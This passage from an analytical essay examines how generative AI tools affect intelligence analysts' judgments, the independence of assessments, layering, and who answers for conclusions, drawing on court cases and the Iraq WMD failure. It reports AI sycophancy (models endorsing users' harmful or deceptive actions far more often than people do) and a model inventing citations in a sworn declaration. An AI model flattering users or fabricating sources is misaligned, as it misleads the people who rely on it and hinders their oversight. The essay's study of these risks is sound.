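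*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured sycophancy in eleven leading models by giving them accounts of things people had done, often in disputes with others, and comparing their replies with human responses. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, including when the user described deceiving or harming someone.

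In separate experiments, participants discussed personal conflicts with a more or a less sycophantic model. Those who used the more sycophantic model were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more. Participants considered the two models about equally objective, so they apparently mistook agreement for an impartial assessment.

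Personal quarrels differ from intelligence questions in ways that could matter. A user describing a quarrel supplies nearly all the facts, while an analyst's tool may have reports that contradict her. Her self-respect also depends less on whether a stranger was checking for surveillance than on whether she treated a friend badly. The experiments therefore don't show how often a tool would endorse an analyst's weak hypothesis, but they suggest she might not notice if it did.

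A tool that agrees too readily can still provide evidence, mainly when it disagrees. In an invented example, an analyst hints at her view, and the tool then agrees 90 per cent of the time if she is right and 80 per cent if she is wrong. If she initially puts her chance of being right at 30 per cent, the tool's agreement should raise her estimate only to about 33 per cent. Its disagreement should lower her estimate to about 18 per cent, because the tool is twice as likely to disagree when she is wrong. An analyst who treats agreement as confirmation and disagreement as a glitch would therefore dismiss the stronger evidence.

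Sycophancy can also make separate analysts look more independent than they are. If two analysts hold opposite views of the suspect's drive, each might get a supportive reply and could cite it as support. If they share a hunch, two supportive replies may add no evidence for it, but a customer reading both reports might count the analysts and the replies as four separate opinions.

### People who resist

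People sometimes ignore a tool that they should follow. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), where members of the public gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

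Some participants in the newer experiments also resisted suggestions. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, about one in four participants with an assistant accepted none of its suggestions. In Shaw and Nave's experiment with a time limit, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never, and they did about as well as people did on a puzzle without a chatbot. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a test of reasoning ability were generally better at resisting them. Xue and colleagues cite a survey in which 58 per cent of financial analysts were reluctant to use generative AI in their research, 55 per cent worried about its accuracy or bias, and only 9 per cent reported that it improved their forecasts.

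Caution is a disadvantage when the tool is right, as Shaw and Nave's chatbot was on some of the puzzles. In *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad*, Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which radiologists found 13.8 per cent more breast cancers with AI assistance. Hospitals can usually confirm such findings with further tests, but agencies often can't confirm a judgment about an adversary's intentions.

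A person can resist advice and still be affected by suggestions. In the experiments on algorithm aversion and appreciation, people knew they were receiving advice and could decide how much weight to give it. An analyst who distrusts AI may easily dismiss an answer labelled "the tool's estimate: 80 per cent", but she has less chance to discount a phrase the tool suggests at the end of her own sentence. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments, telling writers about the bias didn't protect them.

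Logg and colleagues also tested professionals who worked on national security for the US government, so their experiment is the closest of these to intelligence analysis. The professionals made numerical forecasts, then saw advice and could revise their forecasts. They gave the advice less weight than members of the public did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. The advice was a single, clearly labelled number, and the experiment predated tools that draft whole arguments. The experiment measured how much the professionals changed their forecasts, but not whether they could later tell their own conclusions from the advice. None of the other studies of influence described here measured that either, and none involved intelligence analysts.

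## Whether origin matters if the evidence supports the conclusion

Suppose an analyst unknowingly takes from a tool the idea that a suspect is using counter-surveillance, then finds that the surveillance report and the suspect's travel records support it. A customer might fairly ask why it matters where the idea came from.

### The case for ignoring origin

If two reports contain the same evidence, assumptions and reasoning, their conclusions deserve the same confidence, even if a person wrote one and a tool drafted the other. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is what logicians call the genetic fallacy, and accepting a claim for that reason is just as mistaken.

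Intelligence agencies already work much as this argument implies they should. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American research group, based *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) on workshops it held with an Australian partner. The paper explains that academic papers count as their authors' work, while an intelligence report is ultimately the work of one or more agencies. Few reports come from a single analyst, since even a report on a country's domestic politics may need people who know its economy and population. Other offices then coordinate the draft, and supervisors, managers and professional editors review it. A supervisor who suggests counter-surveillance at that stage is not credited in a footnote, and nobody records which colleague had the idea first. This practice fits Thomas Fingar's point that analysis is collaborative.

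Naming the origin could also do harm, because readers might discount a sound argument if they distrust AI, or fail to check a weak one if they admire it. The label might not be accurate either. McMahon thinks any statement about the role of AI in a report would be "uncertain at best" because analysts now search such vast stores of data.

The argument that origin doesn't matter is hard to rebut if the reader can see and judge all the support. A reviewer who has the file open and has considered the obvious alternatives learns little more from hearing that a tool suggested the idea. But a customer such as the president can seldom inspect the support, so how the analyst reached the judgment is evidence of how good that support is.

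### Whether the question has an answer

A more radical view is that the conclusion belongs to nobody, because no single person or instrument did the thinking. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist, set out this theory of distributed cognition in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), after studying navigation on a US Navy ship. Near land, sailors sight landmarks and call out their bearings, a colleague writes them down, and another draws them as lines on a chart. The ship is roughly where the lines cross. No one on the bridge works out the position alone, and using the chart replaces some of the work that a lone navigator would do in his head.

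Debora Pfaff applies the theory to intelligence. She writes that generative AI has "shared cognitive agency" in analysis because it affects how analysts frame a problem and which approaches they consider, and can do so again each time they return to it. On this view, the analyst and the tool jointly worked out what the suspect was doing, just as the sailors jointly found the ship's position.

That may be a good reason to give up on dividing the credit. But other questions about the ship's position do have answers, such as who sighted which landmark, and some of them matter for safety. Two lines are enough to fix a position, but navigators prefer to draw three, because if the three don't meet, somebody has made a mistake. The check works only if the third bearing comes from a separate sighting. If a sailor calculated it from the point where the first two lines crossed, the third line would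 pass through that point even if one of the first two was wrong. Pfaff doesn't conclude that contributions are impossible to separate either, since she recommends that agencies distinguish AI's contributions from people's.

### Counting agreement as evidence

Customers often read more than one assessment of the same question and reasonably become more confident when the assessments agree. How much more confident they should be depends on whether the assessments are independent.

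In an invented example, a customer thinks it equally likely that the suspect was and wasn't checking for surveillance. Two reports arrive, and each favours the hypothesis by 3 to 1, meaning that an analyst would be three times as likely to write such a report if the hypothesis were true as if it were false. If the two analysts worked independently, the customer can multiply the odds:

1 × 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or 90 per cent

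If both analysts repeated one model's answer, the second report adds nothing, and the odds stay at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. In the vocabulary of Directive 203, the hypothesis is "likely", but a customer who treated the reports as independent would think it "very likely". This error grows with the number of reports. With five, the customer would put the probability at 99.6 per cent instead of 75.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose each report supports the hypothesis 75 per cent of the time when it is true and 25 per cent when it is false, and there is an even chance that the second analyst repeated the first one's answer. If the first report supports the hypothesis, the chance that the second agrees is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875 if the hypothesis is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 if it is false. The combined odds are (0.75 × 0.875) / (0.25 × 0.625), or 4.2 to 1, which is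 81 per cent. In this example, the possibility of copying removes more than half of the increase in probability that an independent second report would justify.

Giving each office a different model might not restore independence. In an essay for The Cipher Brief, three intelligence veterans cite research at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford on an "artificial hivemind" effect, in which different models produce similar outputs. If this also happens on intelligence questions, the outputs of two models count for less than two independent opinions.

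Intelligence agencies had trouble with false second opinions long before they had language models. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the CIA believed that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges, while international inspectors found the evidence consistent with Iraq's claim that they were for artillery rockets. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the contractors who analysed the tubes for the CIA received information only from the CIA, heard no briefings from other agencies and finished in one day. The committee treated the exercise as a symptom of "group think", in which group members adjust their opinions to fit the perceived consensus, and refused to count it as a challenge to the CIA's assumptions.

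Analysts have always shared influences, such as teachers, newspapers and office opinion, and someone could cite this to argue that origin is irrelevant. Customers should allow for those influences too, but they can often guess at human connections from the offices named on a report. The office names don't reveal a shared tool, which can influence analysts in several agencies who have never met.

### Judging a conclusion by the judge's record

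When readers can't check a judgment, they can consider how often its source has been right. An analyst and a tool have different track records, so a reader who attributes the judgment to the wrong one will trust it too much or too little.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst has been right in 80 per cent of her judgments about one foreign service, and that a tool has been right in 60 per cent of similar cases. A customer who sees her name on a judgment will expect 80 per cent accuracy. If she simply passed on the tool's answer, the customer should expect 60 per cent. If she checked it first, neither figure applies. For example, if she rejects 20 of the tool's 40 wrong answers and 6 of its 60 right ones, she keeps 74, of which 54 are right, so the customer should expect 73 per cent.

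A good objection to this is that if the analyst has used the same tool in the same way for years, the record of her signed judgments already includes its effect. The customer can rely on that record without knowing which parts came from the tool, just as he can trust a surgeon's results without knowing what her assistants do.

The objection depends on the analyst's working method being stable, which is unlikely at present. An analyst who began using a tool last month built most of her record without it. Tools can also change more abruptly than an experienced analyst's habits usually do. SCSP expects developers to update models almost continuously and urges agencies to budget for several updates a year, so an analyst may not be relying on the same tool this year as last year.

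A track record also applies only to a particular kind of work. An article by veterans in The Cipher Brief advises agencies to ask how a model has performed on the specific type of task and how it tends to fail. This is sensible advice, but it is hard to follow for questions about an adversary's intentions, because events often never show who was right. The analyst's record is hard to establish for the same reason. A customer may therefore have little more than a general impression of either, and the agency's strong reputation could lend unearned credibility to a tool that nobody has tested on the question.

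### How a suggestion becomes evidence

A judgment in one report often becomes a premise in the next. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called this "layering", which it defined as building an assessment mainly from earlier judgments without substantial new reporting. The committee considered the practice legitimate, and often useful, as long as analysts carry forward the uncertainty of the earlier judgments. It found that the 2002 estimate on Iraq sometimes left that uncertainty out.

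In the committee's main example, analysts regarded the presence of a specific tanker truck as a possible sign of activity related to chemical or biological weapons. They relied largely on that assessment to judge that Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons between sites in the spring of 2002. They then relied largely on that judgment to conclude that Iraq had resumed making chemical agents and had stockpiled as much as 500 metric tons, much of it added in the previous year. The estimate included the caveat that analysts had "little specific information" on the stockpile. But the committee found that the estimate never made clear how many layers of judgment lay beneath the conclusion, and readers got the impression of a growing weapons programme.

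If each of three steps in an argument has a 70 per cent chance of being right, given that the steps before it are right, the chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. The conclusion could still be true for some other reason, but a reader who sees only the last step will think the argument is about twice as strong as it is.

The analysts had few new observations that might have corrected them. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned* reported the committee's finding that the CIA had no human source collecting intelligence on the weapons programmes inside Iraq after 1998. Another review, published by the CIA, found that the analysis relied heavily on old information and "untested, long-held assumptions".

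An unmarked suggestion from a tool could start a similar chain. Suppose a tool writes in its summary of the surveillance report that the suspect "drove evasively", and the analyst leaves the word in. Later, an analyst in another office uses a tool to summarise the suspect's history. Its summary says "he has driven evasively before" and accurately cites the first analyst's report. A third analyst then has two reports of evasive driving, and treats the pattern as evidence that the suspect has had training. Both reports come from the one odd drive that the surveillance team saw, and the team reported nothing about his motive.

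The committee's remedy would not have helped here. The first analyst had never marked "evasively" as a judgment, so the second couldn't carry the uncertainty forward.

Analysts made these mistakes in 2002 without language models, so marking judgments more clearly would be worthwhile whether a person or a tool made them. But generative AI could make layering faster and more routine. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes storing analysts' judgments as structured data and, once the collection is large enough, using it to generate new predictive assessments. This would improve on the practice of 2002 by expressing conclusions as calibrated probabilities, which are easier to carry forward than words. However, software can combine probabilities correctly only if it accounts for judgments that share a source. If tools' suggestions enter the collection under analysts' names,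 a later assessment could count one model's opinion as the opinions of many people.

### Software, colleague or source

The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* lists how to distinguish "AI-enabled synthesis" from human judgment among the practical questions now facing the profession. People who work on intelligence have compared generative AI to ordinary software, a colleague and a human source, and each comparison implies a different way of marking what the AI contributes.

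Linda Weissgold, a former CIA deputy director for analysis, prefers to compare generative AI with software. In a webinar reported by MeriTalk, she called it "an analytic tool" and "not a substitute for an analyst". Analysts normally describe software in a note on methods, and the report remains entirely theirs. This approach suits search and translation but is less suited to interpretation, because a language model, unlike a spreadsheet, can suggest what a suspect was trying to do. Readers couldn't tell from a note that "the analyst used a language model" whether the model corrected punctuation or supplied a conclusion.

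Devanny, Dylan and Grossfeld, in *Generative AI and Intelligence Assessment*, recommend using generative AI as a "co-pilot" that frees busy analysts to apply their own expertise and tacit knowledge. SCSP goes further towards treating it as a colleague. It writes of AI "teammates", and its ideal system would work "almost invisibly in the background" and produce drafts that read as if a colleague had written them. Agencies report significant disagreements but don't mark a colleague's individual ideas, so a tool treated as a colleague would usually leave no trace in the report. Yet a human colleague has her own view, can object when others misuse it, and works with a limited number of people, while one model can contribute to every draft in an agency.

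The veterans in The Cipher Brief would manage the tool like a human source. They recall two informants who were articulate, confident and right for months. Both had learned what their handlers wanted to hear and filled gaps in their knowledge with plausible inferences. A case officer handles such informants by testing their claims, looking for corroboration and recording their reliability. SCSP also considers this approach for cases where nobody can fully explain a tool's output, and suggests checking random samples by hand. A report would then attribute each of the tool's claims to the tool and describe the tool's reliability, so readers would also know not to count the same source twice.

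| Comparison | What the report would mark | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | That the analyst used the tool, in a note on methods | Search, sorting, translation | The note doesn't identify borrowed judgments |
| Colleague | Usually nothing, apart from significant disagreement | Questions, objections, early hypotheses | One model may lie behind many apparent opinions |
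| Source | Each claim taken from the tool, with its reliability | Claims the analyst can't check herself | An inference may pass for information |

The last weakness is serious. A human source may have seen the missile, but a tool that explains the suspect's driving has only the file and its training data to go on. An analyst who cites the tool as a source for "he was checking for surveillance" could turn an inference into apparent evidence, which is how layering begins. The essay partly guards against this by insisting that people, not AI, interpret what the information means, but in practice tools do offer interpretations.

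A tool's interpretations are better treated like the opinion of an outside expert. The analyst would consider the expert's record, attribute the opinion, and present it as a judgment, separate from the observations. A reader would count it once, however many reports repeated it. Marking every corrected comma this way would be pointless, so an agency could reasonably treat the same tool as software when using it to translate an intercept and as an expert when using it to explain the speaker's motive.

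### Which meaning of "whose" matters

When two reports agree, a customer deciding how much weight to give them needs to know how much a tool influenced each analyst's conclusion. Origin is only a rough guide to that influence. An analyst who would have reached her conclusion whatever the tool wrote has given a separate opinion, even if the tool produced the sentence first. But if the same question from a tool steered two analysts, their agreement counts for less, even if each wrote every word of her own report.

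A customer who relies on a track record needs to know why the analyst holds the conclusion. The tool's past accuracy is what's relevant if she holds it because the tool gave it, but her own past accuracy in interpreting such evidence matters more if she now holds it because of the travel records.

Only layering requires knowing a claim's origin, and it requires this for every claim. Someone who knows that "evasively" first appeared in a tool's summary can check the surveillance report and see that the team never mentioned a motive. She can also recognise that two later reports of evasive driving are really one. She still needs to know the claim's basis, because good evidence may since have emerged for a claim that began as a tool's guess.

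An analyst's endorsement doesn't help with any of these problems, since two analysts can sign separate reports whose judgments came from the same model. But it does give the customer someone to question.

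## Who answers for the conclusion

A customer who questions the analyst behind a report may want to hear her reasons, to find out whether a mistake was her fault, or to have somebody bear the consequences. People use "accountable" for all three, but different people can be accountable in different senses.

An analyst is answerable for a conclusion if others can properly ask her to give and defend the reasons for it. She deserves blame if she fell short of a standard she could have met, for example by never opening the surveillance report. Liability is a consequence that the law or an employer imposes for a mistake, such as damages or dismissal. If the surveillance team followed the wrong car, an analyst who reasoned well from its report still has to answer questions about her judgment, but she isn't to blame for the error. An employer may be liable for an employee's mistake without being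 at fault or knowing enough to explain it.

A generative AI tool can produce reasons on request, but it has no licence, salary or career to lose, and a different model may have replaced it by the time someone questions the report a month later. Institutions have therefore looked for a person to hold accountable.

### The rule that the signatory answers

Most institutions hold the person who signs the work responsible for its conclusion, regardless of what the tool contributed. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises academic journals, took this position in 2023. It holds that a tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work, and that human authors are responsible even for the parts a tool produced.

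American courts apply an older version of the rule to lawyers. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that, under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a court filing has a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" to check that it is truthful and legally reasonable. In October 2026 a federal committee was due to consider whether Rule 11 needed a separate certification about AI. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the committee's agenda papers recommended against one because Rule 11 already gives courts the tools they need.

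Since 2003, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required equity analysts to certify that a research report accurately reflects their personal views. An analyst who sincerely adopted a view suggested by an AI tool could truthfully sign this, because the certification doesn't cover where her views came from.

McMahon proposes adding a similar rule to the section on objectivity in Directive 203. It would apply whenever an analyst uses generative AI to inform a judgment. Analysts would have to rely on "their own, independent judgment" in writing the assessment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. They would also have to follow the intelligence agencies' ethics framework for AI and their own agency's policies. The rule would cover only assessments and judgments, not the large volumes of data that other software may have processed beforehand.

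He considers the amendment only a start. He also wants a standing working group to study how AI affects the analytic standards, and two committees to anticipate failures. One would write scenarios in which analysts use a tool during a crisis, and the other would work out how the tool could mislead them.

A rule that the analyst who signs a conclusion must answer for it is practical because nobody has to work out how much the tool contributed. The customer knows whom to question, and the analyst has a reason to check the draft. But the rule assumes that she controls what she signs. McMahon's version also assumes that an analyst who can explain a judgment has made it her own, and that agencies can meaningfully require independence.

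### What a signatory controls

The analyst can usually control what she submits, even though she can't control what a tool writes. She can delete "evasively", weaken "probably" to "possibly" or refuse to sign. For many purposes, that is enough to make her answerable for the conclusion, just as a minister answers for a speech that someone else wrote because he could have changed it.

However, an analyst can correct only the problems she can find. If a list of explanations omits sudden illness, she can't add it unless it occurs to her. She may also lack time. If a draft contains 60 claims and each takes five minutes to check, an analyst with two hours can check only 24, but her signature covers all 60. The equity analysts whose forecasts became less accurate after FactSet introduced its AI tool were mostly the busy ones.

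A person who signs a document can also fail to use his control over what it says. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota in January 2025, the state's attorney general defended a law against political deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images. He submitted a declaration that Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor and expert on AI and misinformation, had signed under penalty of perjury. Hancock had drafted it with GPT-4o and had not checked the citations. The declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist and named the wrong authors for a third.

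Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025) gives his explanation. He had typed "[cite]" in his prompts as a reminder to add sources later, and did not notice that the model had filled them in. He already knew and agreed with the three statements that were given false citations, and had meant to cite one of his own articles for one of them. By this account, the tool produced the false citations but not his conclusions.

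Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that the mistake was innocent and did not fault Hancock for using AI in research, but she excluded his whole declaration and did not let the attorney general file a corrected one. Because the case was at an early stage, she applied a looser test than courts use at trial, based on an expert's "competence, personal knowledge and credibility". She didn't dispute Hancock's qualifications, but the false citations destroyed his credibility with her, even if every claim he cited them for was true. Having reached the conclusions himself did not help him, because he had to show that the court could trust what he had sworn to.

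Hancock normally used reference software to check citations in his academic articles, so he could have caught the errors. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, was more concerned with people who have little chance to prevent a failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared them to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. These people take the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and its makers.

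One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Many accounts of the crash focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had left them with little practice flying by hand. An intelligence agency could put an analyst in a similar position by giving her more AI drafts to approve than she could properly read. If one of them led to a bad decision, managers could blame her for signing it and leave the workload and the tool unchanged.

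In the rule's defence, an analyst seldom has to react within seconds, as a pilot might, and excusing her in advance would give her less reason to read closely. These are good arguments if she can refuse to sign without damaging her career. If she can't, her managers should share the blame, since they set her workload and chose the tool.

### What an explanation shows

Charles Ranson, an expert witness in a New York trust dispute, could not have met McMahon's requirement that analysts be able to explain their reasoning. According to the October 2024 decision in *Matter of Weber*, a beneficiary claimed that his trustee had cost him money by keeping a property on Cat Island in the Bahamas. Ranson calculated the beneficiary's damages and used the chatbot Microsoft Copilot to cross-check the figures. Ranson could not remember what he had asked it, say what sources it had used or explain how it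 worked. He insisted that people in his field generally accepted such tools, but couldn't name a publication that supported this.

The judge, Jonathan Schopf, ran a similar calculation in Copilot on three court computers and got three answers, ranging from $948,209.63 to a little over $951,000. They differed by only about 0.3 per cent, but he thought any variation called the tool's reliability into question. He also asked Copilot whether it was reliable, though a model's description of itself is weak evidence.

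Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it and that the evidence should go through a Frye hearing, where the party offering it has to show that the relevant field generally accepts the method. The AI issue did not decide the case, because Schopf had already rejected the claim against the trustee and found Ranson's calculations unreliable for other reasons. Ranson had counted losses from the end of 2004, although the trust did not own the property until 2008. He had also skipped an analysis that he himself called the industry standard, because it would have cost too much.

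*Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that the court didn't need a special rule for AI because experts already have to show the other side the spreadsheets they use to calculate returns, and should have to show their chatbot queries too. This persuasively explains what Ranson did wrong. But the other side can rerun a spreadsheet and get the same number, while Schopf's test suggests that they couldn't have reproduced Copilot's figure exactly even with a complete list of queries.

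Ranson might have done better if he had asked Copilot for a paragraph on its method and learned it. Similarly, an analyst whose tool suggests that the suspect was checking for surveillance can ask it for reasons, the main objections and answers to a supervisor's likely questions. In the choice blindness experiments, people sincerely defended choices they had never made, even without this preparation. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence that the conclusion began with the person giving it.

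A reviewer learns more from a bad explanation than from a good one. Suppose 95 per cent of analysts who worked out a judgment themselves could pass a tough interview about it, and 60 per cent of those who took it from a tool could pass after preparing. With equal numbers of each, 61 per cent of those who passed would have worked out the judgment themselves, but 89 per cent of those who failed would have taken it from the tool.

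The interview is still worth holding, because the customer mainly needs someone who can defend the conclusion now. An analyst who can answer an unexpected question, such as what she would conclude if someone else had been driving, understands the evidence well enough to do that. McMahon's requirement is therefore a good way to test whether an analyst can answer for a conclusion, but a poor way to tell whether it came from her or the tool.

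### Whether an agency can require independence

McMahon probably uses "independent judgment" to mean that an analyst must weigh the evidence herself and reject the tool's answer if she finds it inadequate. If so, his requirement concerns her basis for the conclusion. He can hardly mean a judgment that the tool did not influence, because his amendment covers analysts who use a tool to inform their judgments, and his sample prompt is a request for the tool's own judgment.

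A reviewer can't observe the basis for an analyst's conclusion and has only the report and her explanation to go on. The analyst may not know the basis either, since people often claim a chatbot's ideas as their own. She could break the rule while believing she had followed it.

Institutions impose some duties that nobody can verify. Judges tell jurors to disregard evidence they should not have heard, and regulators depend on an equity analyst's honesty about her own views. Such rules can guide conscientious people, but they are a poor basis for punishing anyone, so institutions that want to penalize violations usually regulate something they can observe. A judge must withdraw from a case in which she has a financial interest, whether or not it would sway her. An agency could similarly require analysts to write down a preliminary view before they consult a tool.

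American courts sometimes have to assess an expert's independence when deciding which documents the other side may see. A federal rule protects drafts of an expert's report. *Rule 26 Expert Discovery* (2026), by the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck, explains that an AI-generated report may still qualify as a protected draft, depending on whether the expert substantially participated in it or merely adopted facts, analysis or a conclusion that AI had supplied. Judges are better placed to answer this than most supervisors, because lawyers can question the expert under oath and may be able to obtain the expert's chats with the AI tool.

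People who ask to see an analyst's AI prompts may not always get them. In a Connecticut case against Shell, a magistrate judge ordered one side to hand over the AI prompts of its expert, Naomi Oreskes, reasoning that an expert's methods are open to examination. As of early December 2026, the order was on hold while a more senior judge reviewed it.

In a Texas lawsuit over a fatal explosion in Houston in 2020, an engineer working as an expert for the manufacturer 3M handed over about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during pretrial questioning. He had asked ChatGPT to "show how 3M is 0% at fault", according to *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026), also by Scarinci Hollenbeck. The jury awarded $61.5 million and assigned 30 per cent of the fault to 3M, but this doesn't show how much the chats affected the jurors.

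That request suggests that the engineer was not independent, but he asked for the conclusion and ChatGPT supplied only the reasons. A reviewer who looked only for conclusions that came from the tool would have missed the problem. The same problem could arise with an analyst whose agency already had a preferred answer.

### Many contributors, credit and blame

Colleagues, supervisors and editors all shape an intelligence report. If the analyst uses a generative AI tool, so do the developer who trained it and the officials who bought it. In a 1980 article on public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a government's decisions that it can be hard to say who is morally responsible for the result.

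Thompson preferred to judge responsibility by asking what each person contributed, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. He rejected two traditional solutions as general answers. Holding the most senior person responsible may blame an official who had no way of knowing about the mistake, and holding the whole group responsible ignores differences in what people did.

Thompson's approach gives good reason not to use the signatory rule to decide who is to blame. The customer needs one person to question, but several people can be fully at fault for the same error, just as each voter in a 6 to 5 majority can be decisive. If a report wrongly states that the suspect drove "evasively", the analyst may be to blame for not checking the word, her manager for giving her only an hour to review the draft, and another official for buying a tool that nobody had tested.

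Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues argued in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023) that people who produce something valuable with a language model may deserve less credit than they would for unaided work, because they contributed less skill and effort. But they can still deserve full blame for something harmful if they were careless. An analyst who signs off on a tool's judgment may therefore get less credit if it is right, but will still be blamed for not checking it if it is wrong.

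An analyst may deserve little credit for a conclusion that the tool suggested and still be to blame if it is wrong, because credit and blame depend on different things. A driver deserves little praise for a clever short cut that her navigation system found, but she is to blame if she follows its directions into a river. The analyst can also earn credit for her own contributions, such as obtaining the travel records or rejecting the tool's bad explanations. In a later experiment in four countries, Earp and colleagues found that people generally gave a user more credit for good work produced with a model personalised on her earlier writing than with a standard one. Personalisation made little difference to how much they blamed her for harmful work.

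Even if the asymmetry is fair, it gives analysts a reason to hide their use of AI. An analyst who expects less credit for a good report and the same blame for a bad one gains nothing by mentioning the tool. The signatory rule does not change this, since she is accountable for the report whether or not she mentions the tool.

### Conclusions with nobody to question

The signatory rule works only if someone signs the report. When Michael Ellis disclosed in April 2026 that the CIA had used AI to produce an intelligence report, press accounts differed on how much the software had done by itself. Defense One reported that the agency had used AI to "generate" an intelligence report for the first time. That could still mean an officer chose the question, corrected the draft and approved it. Semafor reported that AI had written it "without human involvement".

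Neither outlet quoted Ellis's exact words on the point or reported who reviewed the document, whether any customer received it or whose name was on it. The document's contents matter too, because intelligence officers also use "report" for a document that passes on what a source said, with little or no judgment added. Software that turned an intercept into such a document would raise fewer difficulties than software that assessed a government's intentions.

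If Semafor's account is right and the report contained judgments, the CIA could still accept blame for any mistakes. But no analyst would have reached those judgments through her own reasoning. If a policymaker asked why the agency believed them, someone would have to reconstruct an argument.

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour. The makers and operators of a machine that learns can't always predict what it will do, so there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for the harm it causes.

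The gap is usually narrower in intelligence analysis, because a tool that drafts a report does no harm until people send the report out and act on it. They are responsible for doing so even if they can't predict everything the tool will write, just as a dog's owner is responsible for letting it off the lead. In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior officer accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon did. A CIA director could do the same for reports that AI wrote alone. This would settle who took the blame, but it wouldn't help the director explain the conclusions, so a gap in answerability would remain.

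American courts face a similar gap when a party offers AI output without an expert to explain it. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an expert who relies on AI must show that her methods are reliable. But the rule doesn't clearly apply if the witness is a technician who only pressed a button. In a passage reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule of evidence squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

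Proposed Rule 707 is meant to close this gap. If AI output would count as expert testimony had it come from a person, the party offering it would have to meet the same standards as for an expert, showing that the output would help the judge or jury, was based on sufficient facts or data, and came from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Bellin looks for a solution in the hearsay rule, which restricts second-hand statements. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the drafters did not simply rely on that rule because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

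Under the revised draft that Furman's committee preferred, the party offering AI evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing tests with a low error rate. Such tests would suit facial recognition, because testers can know who is in each photograph, but not judgments about an adversary's intentions. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from a lawyers' group, warns that even if AI evidence is reliable enough to admit, the other side may have no meaningful way to challenge it at trial without an expert to cross-examine.

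Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposed rule for public comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. The comments were mixed, and in May 2026 the committee decided not to proceed for the time being. The revised draft would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

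On 15 October the committee heard from panels of experts, who struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" evidence from the output of ordinary software, Baker Botts reports. By 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules, according to *Judiciary Stuck in AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026). For now, an expert who relies on AI in federal court must still satisfy Rule 702, but a party that offers AI output without an expert may not have to.

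## Ways of keeping a record of who contributed what

An agency can gather better evidence of who contributed what during the work than after it. A lawyer can question an expert witness under oath about how she used an AI tool, but an intelligence customer may not think to ask until months after the report, when the analyst no longer remembers which ideas were hers. Analysts can cite the tool in the report, software can log their use of it, analysts can write down their own view before consulting it, and a colleague can work through the same file without it. The table compares what these methods can establish.

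| Method | Origin | Influence | Basis | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and citation | Only if attached to a particular claim | No | Stated reasons only | Yes, through the signed report |
| Provenance record | Yes, for anything typed or pasted | No, only the order of events | Hints, such as which documents the analyst opened | Yes, claim by claim |
| Judging first | Yes, for the analyst's first view | An estimate, from how far she moved | Her reasons before the tool could supply any | No |
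| Independent re-derivation | No | An average over many cases | No, but it tests whether the evidence is sufficient | Only by the second analyst |

### Disclosure and citation

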